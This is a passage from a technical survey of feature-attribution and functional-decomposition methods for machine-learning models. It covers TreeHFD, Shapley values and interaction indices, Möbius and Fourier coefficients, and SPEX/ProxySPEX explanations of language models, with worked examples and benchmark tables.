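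Bénard tested TreeHFD on F = sin(2πx1) + x1x2 + x3x4, using six standard normal features with pairwise correlations of 0.5. The true components of this model have formulas, and the interaction between features 1 and 2 is the same as in the product example, with a variance of 0.45. With 5,000 rows and 100 boosted trees, TreeHFD estimated this interaction with a mean squared error of 0.04. The pairwise version of TreeSHAP in the xgboost library had an error of 0.35, so it missed most of the component.

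More surprisingly, TreeSHAP was even further from the marginal interaction (an error of 0.77) and the conditional one (0.68). Bénard concludes that TreeSHAP is strongly connected to the generalized decomposition, but offers no theory to explain the connection. TreeSHAP also does not seem to converge to that decomposition. Its total error over all components stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

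On nine public datasets, TreeHFD's main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced the boosted models with errors between 0.1% and 3% of the output variance. The largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was 0.07. For TreeSHAP, the largest such correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.90 across the datasets where Bénard could compute it.

On the California housing data, TreeSHAP assigned 16% of the output variance to the interaction between longitude and latitude, while TreeHFD assigned only 4%. TreeHFD's plot of the main effect of longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which TreeSHAP's plot largely misses. TreeSHAP also hid the lower house prices in the north and east of the state by assigning them to the interaction.

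### Formulas for categorical and continuous features

TreeHFD has to read the internal structure of the trees. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, treat the model as a black box, but require categorical features. They construct building blocks that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality automatically. For two binary features, the block for the interaction is

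+1/p(x1,x2) if the features are equal, and −1/p(x1,x2) if they differ,

where p is the probability of the input. Averaging over x2 multiplies each value by its probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves +1 and −1, so the average is zero. In the AND example the values are 2.5 and −10, and multiplying them by 0.04 gives the interaction that purification found, without any iteration.

Features with more than two categories need several blocks, each comparing one category with the last category. Solving a system of linear equations gives the weight of each block. The weights are unique if every combination of categories has a positive probability. The system is small enough to solve exactly for up to roughly 10,000 combinations. The exact method took 0.5 seconds on a dataset with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds on one with 12,960.

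Most real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of feature values, so many decompositions fit equally well. Ferrere and colleagues choose among them with a greedy search that goes through the blocks from low order to high and keeps each one that adds something new on the observed inputs. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, 86 blocks for the constant and main effects reproduced the classifier almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. Main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance of a model that classifies poker hands, as expected, because the class of a hand depends on how its cards combine. For a network trained on black-and-white images of digits, main effects explained 54% of the variance, and 10,000 blocks explained 86% after 15 minutes.

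The greedy search also chooses arbitrarily between duplicate features. In one synthetic test, the model was the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5x3, and x3 was an exact copy of x2. The search gave x3 no component, even though x3 is in the formula, because x2 came earlier in the list. Reordering the columns would reverse the result. Ferrere and colleagues correctly attribute this non-uniqueness to the data rather than to their method, but a user who sees a zero for x3 still needs to know that the choice was arbitrary.

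In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues extend the construction to continuous features under Stone's assumption of a box and a bounded density. Legendre polynomials, which average to zero over the interval from −1 to 1, replace the +1 and −1, and the density of the features in S replaces the probability. There are now infinitely many blocks. Ferrere and colleagues prove that these blocks form a Riesz basis, which means that every function with finite variance has exactly one set of weights and that small changes in the function cause only small changes in the weights.

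To apply the formula, Ferrere and colleagues keep only main effects and pairs with polynomials of limited degree, estimate the densities from data and fit the weights by least squares. On six datasets and four types of model, this reproduced at least 85% of the variance of the model's output. Knowing the structure of the trees seems to help, since on California housing the method reproduced 86% of a boosted model, while TreeHFD reproduced 99% of its own boosted model. Dividing by an estimated density is risky where data are sparse, because a small error in the density can greatly change a block. Ferrere and colleagues present the estimator as a proof of concept and do not yet have a theory of its errors.

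Another response to these difficulties is to change the constraint. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Schmid, 2026) presents stacked orthogonality, which Schmid developed with Köhler and others. This condition requires the sum of all pairwise interactions to be uncorrelated with the sum of the main effects, and likewise at each higher order. The model's variance is then the sum of the variances at each order. For a random forest that predicts the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay, main effects accounted for 90.8% of the variance. To compute the components, Schmid's group fits a sum of small neural networks to the model's predictions, then moves any part of the interactions that lower-order terms can express into those terms.

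This condition doesn't guarantee that an unused feature gets no effect. If the product example has a third feature, x3, also correlated at 0.5 with the other two, and F = x1x2 is unchanged, the best approximation of F by a sum of main effects includes a term of about 0.06(x3² − 1). Hooker's decomposition gives x3 no effect, because it requires the interaction between x1 and x2 to be orthogonal only to functions of x1 alone and functions of x2 alone.

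### The word "pure" in the conditional branch

Fumagalli and colleagues call the Möbius coefficient m(S) a pure interaction under all three removal rules, meaning that the score includes no components of larger sets. This remains true when features are correlated, because it depends only on which terms enter the sum. Lengerich and colleagues use "pure" to mean that the component itself is free of lower-order effects, and m(S) need not be pure in that sense. Fumagalli and colleagues note that dependent features make the components non-orthogonal and that alternative definitions exist, but their scheme keeps the recursion.

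The marginal interaction in the product example is not orthogonal either, so correlation affects both branches. But marginal removal still produces an interaction only if the model has one. A conditional interaction may not be orthogonal, and it can appear when the model has no interaction. Its sign can also be misleading, as with AND. It measures how far the expected prediction given both features differs from what we get by adding their separate effects on the expected prediction. This is reasonable to measure when studying information in the data, but anyone who wants to claim that a model combines two features should use marginal or generalized components.

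The generalized components would also fit into the scheme as another explanation game. Ferrere and colleagues define v(S) as the sum of the components inside S, so the components are the Möbius coefficients of v, and Shapley values follow in the usual way. The practical obstacle is that we have to estimate the decomposition before we can compute v(S), whereas the three removal rules let us compute it for one subset without knowing the others.

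## Pure, partial and full effects of a single feature

The removal rule determines the components, but each feature appears in many of them. In a model with ten features, each feature has one main effect and takes part in 511 interactions. A feature's single score therefore depends on how much of those interactions the explanation method counts.

Suppose a bank's model uses income, savings and age. Fumagalli and colleagues define the pure effect of income as the change in the prediction when the model receives only income. The full effect is the change when only income is removed from the complete input. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of income over these two cases and all those in between.

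| Effect of feature i | Definition | Möbius coefficients in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | v(i) − v(∅) | m(i) only |
| Partial | average gain from adding i, over all orders of the features | m(i), plus an equal share of every interaction that includes i |
| Full | v(D) − v(−i) | m(i), plus the whole of every interaction that includes i |

The last column follows because v(T) is the sum of the coefficients of all subsets of T. So v(i) − v(∅) is m(i). v(D) is the sum of all the coefficients, and v(−i) is the sum of those for subsets without i, so v(D) − v(−i) is the sum of the coefficients for all subsets that contain i.

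### Why averaging over orders gives equal shares

The partial effect of feature i is its average contribution over all orders in which features can be added one at a time, starting from none. If T is the set of features added before i, then i contributes v(T ∪ i) − v(T). This average is the Shapley value, which Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

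Many orders put the same set T before i. Grouping them gives the usual formula:

φ(i) = Σ [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)] / (d · C(d−1, |T|)), summing over all subsets T of −i.

Here C(d−1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| of the other d−1 features. The factor d is there because i is equally likely to come in any of the d positions.

To find what happens to the interactions, we can rewrite each contribution in Möbius coefficients, as in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025):

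v(T ∪ i) − v(T) = Σ m(L ∪ i), summing over all subsets L of T.

So feature i collects the coefficient m(S) only if all the other members of S are already present, which means that i is the last member of S to arrive. Each member of S is last in the same number of orders. Feature i therefore collects m(S) in a fraction 1/|S| of the orders, and

φ(i) = Σ m(S)/|S|, summing over all sets S that contain i.

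For the running example F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 at the input (1,1,1), feature 1 contributes 1 if it comes first or follows only feature 3, which happens in three of the six orders. It contributes 2 if it follows only feature 2, which happens in one order, and 3 if it comes last, which happens in two. The average is (3·1 + 2 + 2·3)/6 = 11/6. Splitting each term's coefficient equally among its features gives the same result, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

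| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Full | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The prediction is 5 and the constant is 0, so only the partial effects add up to the prediction. The pure effects leave out both interactions. The full effects count the interaction of features 1 and 2 twice and the three-way interaction three times.

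A formula in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) connects all three effects. Suppose each of the other features is present with probability t, independently of the rest. The other members of S are then all present with probability t^(|S|−1), so the expected contribution of i is

g(t) = Σ m(S) t^(|S|−1), summing over all sets S that contain i.

g(t) is the pure effect at t = 0 and the full effect at t = 1. The average of t^(|S|−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/|S|, so the average of g is the Shapley value. For feature 1 in the example, g(t) = 1 + t + t², which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 1.83.

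### The axioms behind the Shapley value

The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set of other features get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never contributes anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

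Pure and full effects also satisfy the last three axioms, so efficiency is what separates the Shapley value from them.

The uniqueness proof is short if we use Möbius coefficients. If a game has only one non-zero coefficient, m(S), for a non-empty set S, then features outside S are dummies and get zero. Features in S are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes each score m(S)/|S|. Every game is a sum of such games and a constant, so by linearity we can add up the scores.

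*The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) justifies the Shapley value without axioms, by the fact that it divides each coefficient equally among the features involved. Equal division is easy to understand, but it is not the only reasonable choice. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes the proportional Shapley value, which divides each coefficient in proportion to the features' individual effects. In the running example at the input (2,1,1), feature 1 alone gives 2, feature 2 alone gives 1, and their interaction gives 2. The Shapley value assigns 1 from this interaction to each feature, while the proportional Shapley value assigns 4/3 to feature 1 and 2/3 to feature 2.

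The proportional rule violates linearity because its shares depend on the game. It also fails when the individual values add up to zero, which can easily happen in explanations because features can push a prediction in opposite directions. Equal division avoids this problem, but it is a convention, since nothing in the model shows that two features deserve equal credit for an interaction they only produce together.

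### When interactions have opposite signs

If all of a feature's interactions are positive, its partial effect lies between its pure and full effects. Negative interactions can change this order, reverse signs or cancel effects completely. The table below gives the scores of feature 1 when every input is 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0.

| Model | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 (logical AND) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
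| x1 + x2 − x1x2 (logical OR) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 − 2x1x2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x1x2 − x1x2x3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| x1x2 − x1x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AND and OR have the same partial effects, although AND requires both features and OR requires only one. The pure and full effects distinguish the two. Full effects alone would be misleading for OR, because they are zero for both features even though the output depends entirely on those features.

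In the third model, feature 1 raises the output by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 when feature 2 is present, so its Shapley value is zero. In the last model, all three scores for feature 1 are zero, although it appears in every term. It adds 1 when only feature 2 is present and subtracts 1 when only feature 3 is. The dummy axiom guarantees that an irrelevant feature scores zero, but a relevant feature can score zero too.

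Pure effects can also vanish because of averaging. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with the term 3x1x2, where x1 is normally distributed with mean zero and x2 is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Feature 1 has a slope of 3 in one half of the data and −3 in the other, so its pure effect under marginal removal is zero everywhere, while its full effect is 3x1x2. The paper also proves that, under one removal rule, any difference between a feature's pure, partial and full effects consists entirely of interactions. This result makes it possible to search for regions of the data where the effects agree.

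### A word that changes sign

Fumagalli and colleagues found such a reversal in a language model that rates film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They gave it the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and replaced words with the model's mask token, a placeholder for hidden text. The complete sentence scored 0.81. With every word masked, the score was still 0.54, so the model leans towards positive ratings.

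The word "but" lowered the rating on its own, so its pure effect was negative. Its partial effect was positive because its share of the strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable" outweighed its negative main effect. This makes sense, since "but" after "bad" suggests that praise will follow.

The pure effects of "bad" and "acting" were also negative, and their partial effects were less negative. Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that the negative score for "acting", a neutral word, may indicate a bias in the model. The full effects of the words were mostly positive.

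This example is only one sentence, and the pure effects come from unusual inputs in which every word except one is masked. A full effect masks only one word, so its input stays much closer to real text. The partial and full effects are therefore more useful for understanding what "but" does in this review, while the pure effect is more useful for finding words that the model treats as positive or negative regardless of context.

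### How correlation changes the three effects

Correlated features can also drive the three effects apart. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this with four normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the function

F = 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

The fourth feature is noise that the function ignores. They set the correlation between every pair of features to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and fitted a linear model with the correct terms to 10,000 samples. They then explained the prediction at (1,1,1,1) and repeated the experiment 30 times with different random seeds.

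All three removal rules gave the same results when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, baseline removal still gave the same scores, but marginal removal changed some of them because it averages over the removed features jointly. The average of x1x2 equals the correlation, so the pure effect of feature 3 rose from 2 to 2.9 at a correlation of 0.9.

Conditional removal changed the scores much more. The fitted models were almost perfect, so we can calculate the expected scores from the formula:

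| | Features 1 and 2 (each) | Feature 3 | Feature 4 (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, correlation 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial, correlation 0 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Full, correlation 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Pure, correlation 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Partial, correlation 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| Full, correlation 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the noise feature's pure effect nearly matches those of the other features. The full effects shrink because removing feature 1 barely changes the expected prediction when its value can be inferred from the other three features.

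The noise feature's full effect is zero, as it is for any feature the model ignores, because the remaining features determine the prediction. Conditional pure and partial effects, unlike conditional full effects, can be nonzero for unused features. However, conditional full effects can make important features look almost irrelevant when each has a close substitute.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a model with only the terms 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3. The pure, partial and full effects were identical under baseline and marginal removal. When the features were correlated, however, conditional removal introduced spurious interactions that made the effects differ.

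### The cost of a partial effect

A pure or full effect takes two evaluations of the game. Computing either one for all d features takes only d + 1 evaluations, because the features share v(∅) or v(D). Exact partial effects need all 2^d values. For ten features, that means 1,024 evaluations instead of 11, or about half a million model calls with marginal removal over 512 background inputs. The same values also give the pure and full effects, so a user who has computed exact Shapley values can compare all three without further evaluations.

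Sampling random orders takes less computation. Each order requires d + 1 evaluations and gives one contribution per feature. These contributions add up to v(D) − v(∅), so the estimated scores satisfy efficiency even with a small sample, although individual scores may be inaccurate.

KernelSHAP instead uses regression to fit d scores so that, for each subset S, the constant plus the scores of the features in S approximates v(S). It weights each subset in proportion to 1/(C(d,s) · s(d−s)), where s is the subset's size, and requires an exact match for the empty and complete sets. If the regression includes all subsets, the fitted scores are the Shapley values. In practice, the method uses a sample of subsets and must solve a new regression for every prediction.

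### Reading Shapley values off an additive model

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) avoids the repeated calculation by training a generalized additive model whose terms are the components. A generalized additive model is a constant plus a learned function of each feature, and can also include functions of selected pairs or larger sets. Once we know these functions, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of the functions that include it, each weighted by 1/|S|, where S is the set of features the function uses.

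Ordinary training would not produce the right functions, because a pairwise term can absorb parts of the main effects without changing the predictions. InstaSHAP prevents this by hiding random sets of features during training. It minimizes

E[(F_S(x) − Σ g_T(x_T))²], summing over the terms T that lie inside S,

where the average is over random inputs x and random subsets S drawn with the KernelSHAP weights. A term counts only if all its features are visible. The terms inside every S then have to add up to F_S, which is the same requirement that makes the recursion's components unique. If the additive model includes every set with a non-zero component, the ideal solution is g_T = f_T. If it leaves some out, the Shapley values are approximations.

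InstaSHAP uses conditional removal and gets F_S from a network trained on partly hidden inputs. The resulting terms, which Enouen and Liu call "purified", are the conditional components from the recursion, not Hooker's orthogonal ones.

An earlier method, FastSHAP, trains a network to output the Shapley values directly, and each score can depend on the whole input in any way. InstaSHAP approximated the true values better than FastSHAP in tests on ten features arranged in five correlated pairs, but the target functions contained only low-order interactions, which somewhat favoured InstaSHAP.

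The additive model also retains information that Shapley values lose. Enouen and Liu analyse F = x1 + x1x2 for two standard normal features with correlation ρ. At the input (1,1), their formulas give feature 2 a pure effect of ρ and a full effect of 1 − ρ, so its partial effect, which is the Shapley value, is 0.5 at every correlation. When ρ = 0, the 0.5 comes entirely from a positive interaction. When ρ = 1, it comes from a main effect of 1 and half of an interaction of −1. The Shapley value is therefore the same whether feature 2 matters through its combination with feature 1 or merely duplicates it.

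Enouen and Liu therefore propose that, before trusting SHAP on a dataset, users train an additive model with only main effects and check whether it is as accurate as the original model. They compared three kinds of model on three datasets.

| Dataset and measure | Neural network | Main effects only | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, error as a share of variance | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
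| Forest tree species, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the bike data, the main missing term was an interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day, since people travel at different times at weekends. Additive models with a few interactions closed the gap on both tabular datasets but not on the photographs, even with terms covering blocks of 3 × 3 image patches. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies image classifiers, though they acknowledge that a better additive architecture might reduce the gap.

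A failed check is a warning that single-feature scores hide interactions. A passed check is less conclusive when features are correlated, because conditional Shapley values can credit an unused feature even for F = x1, which a main-effects model fits perfectly. Enouen and Liu prove that, with correlated features, some functions are sums of single-feature terms but still have conditional interactions. The additive model itself explains these functions better than the Shapley values do.

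## Effects of a group and of an interaction

The score of "but" in the film review changed sign because of interactions with other words. Identifying those words requires scores for sets of features rather than single words.

A score for a set S of features can measure their joint effect or their interaction effect. The joint effect is everything the features contribute together, including what each contributes alone. The interaction effect is only what they add beyond the contributions of their smaller subsets. If a bank's model adds up its inputs, income and savings can have a large joint effect, but their interaction effect is zero.

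Both effects depend on which other features are present. If T is a set of features outside S, the joint contribution of S on top of T is v(T ∪ S) − v(T). For the pair {1,2}, the interaction on top of T is

v(T ∪ {1,2}) − v(T ∪ {1}) − v(T ∪ {2}) + v(T),

and larger sets continue the alternating signs. Fumagalli and colleagues take T to be empty for the pure effect and to be all the other features for the full effect. The partial effect averages over the possible sets T. In Möbius coefficients:

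| | Joint effect of S | Interaction effect of S |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | every m(T) with T non-empty and inside S | m(S) only |
| Partial | a share of every m(T) where T has a feature in S | a share of every m(T) where T contains all of S |
| Full | the whole of every m(T) where T has a feature in S | the whole of every m(T) where T contains all of S |

The Shapley version of the partial effect treats S as one player who joins the others in random order. A set T with r features outside S then involves r + 1 players. They split m(T) equally, as before, so S gets 1/(r + 1) of it.

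The running example is F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 at (1,1,1). When S = {1,2}, feature 3 is the only feature outside S, so there are two cases to average.

| | Without feature 3 (pure) | Average (partial) | With feature 3 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effect | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3.5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Interaction effect | 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.5 | 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2 |

The pure joint effect excludes interactions with outside features but, despite its name, includes the main effects of the group's members, which make up 2 of the 3 units here. ArchAttribute, a method that scores groups of features against a baseline, reports this quantity, so a high score is not evidence that the features interact. Conversely, a group can have a strong interaction and no joint effect. For F = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 at (1,1), with removed features set to 0, each feature alone raises the output by 1, but together they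 leave it at 0. The joint effect is 0 and the interaction effect is −2.

A joint effect takes as many evaluations of the game as the effect of a single feature, whatever the size of the group, while a pure or full interaction effect takes 2^|S|. Joint effects of overlapping groups count some components more than once. For main effects, partitioning the features into disjoint groups avoids this. If v(S) is a variance instead of a prediction, the pure and full joint effects are the Sobol′ indices of sensitivity analysis.

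### Competing interaction indices

The partial interaction effect with Shapley weights is called the Shapley interaction index. For single features it equals the Shapley value, so the single-feature scores already add up to the prediction minus the constant. Adding the scores for pairs usually makes the total too large. In the running example, the three features' scores sum to 5 and the three pairs' scores sum to 2.5, which gives a total of 7.5 for a prediction of 5.

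*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares the axioms behind the Shapley interaction index and its rivals. The Shapley interaction index satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, along with a recursive axiom under which the interaction of a pair is the change in one feature's score when the other becomes present. It does not satisfy efficiency. For explanations limited to sets of at most k features, efficiency means that the scores of all these sets add up to v(D) − v(∅). When k is 1, only the Shapley value satisfies the four standard axioms. For larger k, many indices satisfy them, so researchers have to add another requirement to single one out.

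**k-Shapley values** keep the Shapley interaction index for sets of exactly k features and adjust the scores of smaller sets to restore efficiency. They no longer satisfy the recursive axiom.

**Shapley–Taylor** gives every set smaller than k only its own Möbius coefficient. It splits each larger interaction equally among the sets of exactly k features that the interaction contains. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines these scores through random orderings, as the Shapley value does. The index keeps the four standard axioms and replaces the recursive axiom with one that prevents sets smaller than k from receiving a share of a larger interaction.

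**Faith-SHAP** also satisfies the four standard axioms, but its scores come from KernelSHAP's regression, extended from single features to sets of up to k features. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index defined by such a regression satisfies all four axioms.

**Joint Shapley values** measure joint contributions instead of interactions. In *Joint Shapley Values*, Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) let groups of up to k features arrive together and require the scores of all these groups to add up to the total. Under their null axiom, a group scores zero if it adds nothing to any set of other features. This replaces the usual dummy axiom for interactions, under which any group containing an unused feature scores zero.

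In practice, the indices differ in how they treat interactions above order k. The table shows how each index, with k = 2, divides an interaction worth 1 in a model with no other effects.

| Index | Three-way: each feature | Three-way: each pair | Four-way: each feature | Four-way: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| k-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
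| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-SHAP | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Joint Shapley | 5/18 | 1/18 | 11/60 | 2/45 |

The negative entries are corrections. Three pairs at 1/2 each exceed the interaction by 1/2, and the single features subtract the excess.

These rules can give opposite explanations. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three binary features are 1, the input is (1,1,1), and removing a feature sets it to 0. With k = 2, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each feature nothing, while Faith-SHAP and k-Shapley values give each feature 1/3 and each pair nothing. This is because two features reinforce each other when the third is absent and are redundant when it is present, so their interaction is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Joint Shapley values give 1/9 to each feature and 2/9 to each pair.

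Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley–Taylor with a game of 11 workers. When at least two work on a task, each worker adds 1 unit of output and each pair loses 0.2 units through friction, so the total for all 11 is zero. Shapley–Taylor with k = 2 gives zero to every worker and every pair, as if neither had any effect. Faith-SHAP gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the game.

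The zeros for single workers are correct as pure effects because one worker alone produces nothing, but the zeros for pairs are harder to defend because two workers alone produce 1.8 units. Shapley–Taylor therefore suits a reader who wants the exact components below order k and accepts the top order as a remainder. Faith-SHAP is better for approximating the whole game compactly, but its low-order scores are mixtures that change with k.

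Joint Shapley values are harder to interpret. For F = x1 with three independent uniform features and k = 3, Harris and colleagues found an average absolute score of 0.122 for feature 1 and 0.049 for the pair {1,2}, although F does not depend on feature 2. The pair's score is nonzero because the method measures joint contributions, and adding the pair changes the prediction. The scores are also small because overlapping groups share one total. In the running example with k = 2, the pair {1,2} gets 0.72, while its partial joint effect is 3.5.

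### From the Shapley value to the full decomposition

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, introduced k-Shapley values under the name n-Shapley values. They start from the Shapley values at k = 1 and raise k one step at a time. At each step, sets of exactly k features get their Shapley interaction index, I(S). The scores of smaller sets change by

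B(k−|S|) · Σ I(S ∪ K), summing over all sets K of k − |S| features outside S,

where the B are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence beginning −1/2, 1/6, 0 after its initial 1. These multipliers keep the total equal to the prediction. At k = d the scores are the Möbius coefficients, and hence the components of the full decomposition at the explained input. In the running example this takes three steps:

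| k | Features 1 and 2 (each) | Feature 3 | {1,2} | {1,3} and {2,3} (each) | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At k = 2, features 1 and 3 appear to interact as a pair. Their score of 0.5 is half of the three-way interaction, and it disappears once that interaction has its own entry.

Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that if a model can be written without interactions above order k, then k-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP all return the components exactly under marginal removal, so the choice of index does not matter. Under conditional removal, this requires independent features, because correlation can create spurious higher-order interactions. Users can therefore detect higher-order interactions by computing the scores for successive values of k and checking whether they change,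 although interactions of opposite sign can cancel and leave the scores unchanged.

Some models need interactions of very high order. On several small datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg compared the average degree of interaction in different classifiers, weighting each component by its magnitude. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than an additive model without interactions, so a high degree of interaction does not indicate a better model.

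High-order interactions are also difficult to estimate. The coefficient of a seven-way interaction combines 128 values of v, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is about 11 times that of a single value. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction. With up to a million samples per value of v, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction reliably, not measure it precisely. Small samples also produced spurious lower-order effects.

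### Searching for a few large interactions

Listing every interaction is impossible for long inputs. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, even before counting larger groups. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It explains language models by masking words or sentences, a form of baseline removal.

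SPEX works with Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. It writes the game as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| c(T), summing over all sets T,

so each term changes sign according to whether S contains an even or odd number of the features in T. Each c(T) is an average over all 2^d masks, which prevents the build-up of noise that affects Möbius coefficients. Multiplied by (−2)^|T|, it is a partial interaction effect in which every outside feature halves the share of a larger interaction. Other scores follow by formula, including m(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ c(T), summed over all T that contain S.

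The search borrows from the error-correcting codes used in digital communication:

1. Choose masks in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in 256 separate sums. Most coefficients are nearly zero, so many sums contain only one large coefficient. Repeat with two other random patterns.
2. Query the model again with selected features switched between kept and masked. This reverses the sign of c(T) if it switches an odd number of the features in T.
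3. Decode the sequence of signs to find T. The code tolerates some wrong signs caused by small coefficients.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it, which may isolate further ones, and repeat.

Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks per input. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always predicting the average. The comparison included LIME, which fits a sparse linear model to masked inputs.

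| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 (k = 4) |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 (k = 2) |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | not feasible |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | not feasible |

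For the longest reviews, SPEX used about 82 coefficients on average. Its advantage over LIME shrinks with length, and at 1,000 words SPEX leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained. SHAP's poor scores are partly due to the test. Shapley values only have to add up for the complete input, and KernelSHAP gives most weight to masks that keep almost all or almost none of the input, whereas the test's random masks keep about half.

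SPEX needed about 16,000 model calls for the shortest inputs and 43,000 for inputs of 1,000 to 2,000 features. The slow growth is impressive, but with 14 or fewer features, evaluating every subset would take fewer calls.

The interactions can be informative. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the double negative "never fails", while single-word methods score both words as positive. For one question with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations only list the relevant items and don't show how they combine. Agreement with them shows that SPEX finds relevant text, but is weaker evidence that the interactions are right.

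### Fewer model calls with boosted trees

Tens of thousands of calls are impractical for many large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the calls. They noticed that large coefficients tend to form hierarchies. When a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one feature did too.

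ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its output from the mask. Such trees learn hierarchies well because they add features to a path one split at a time. An exact algorithm then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients, about 200 of which are enough to preserve the accuracy. On reviews and other passages of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked text better than a sparse linear model did. It reduced computing time about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model, which was less than the reduction in model calls.

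A model can have a hierarchy of Fourier coefficients without having a hierarchy of components. The logical AND of three features has a single Möbius coefficient when removal means setting to 0, but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset. Some of the observed hierarchy may therefore come from the choice of coefficients. The search is just as useful, but users should convert the result to Möbius coefficients before claiming that a pair of words interacts when the other words are removed. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do worse when the large coefficients are not hierarchical.

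The players in the game can also be parts of the model, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched off sets of heads and used accuracy on history questions as v(S). Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the effect in deeper layers. Using these interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than using single-head scores.

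## Importance for the whole model, by variance and by loss

A bank may want to know which features matter across all its customers, and not only for one applicant. Fumagalli and colleagues define two explanation games for this purpose. The sensitivity game assigns each subset the variance of its reduced prediction over the data, and the risk game assigns it the negative expected loss:

- v(S) = Var[F_S(X)] for the sensitivity game,
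- v(S) = −E[ℓ(F_S(X), Y)] for the risk game,

where Y is the true outcome and ℓ is a loss such as squared error. Pure, partial and full effects keep their definitions.

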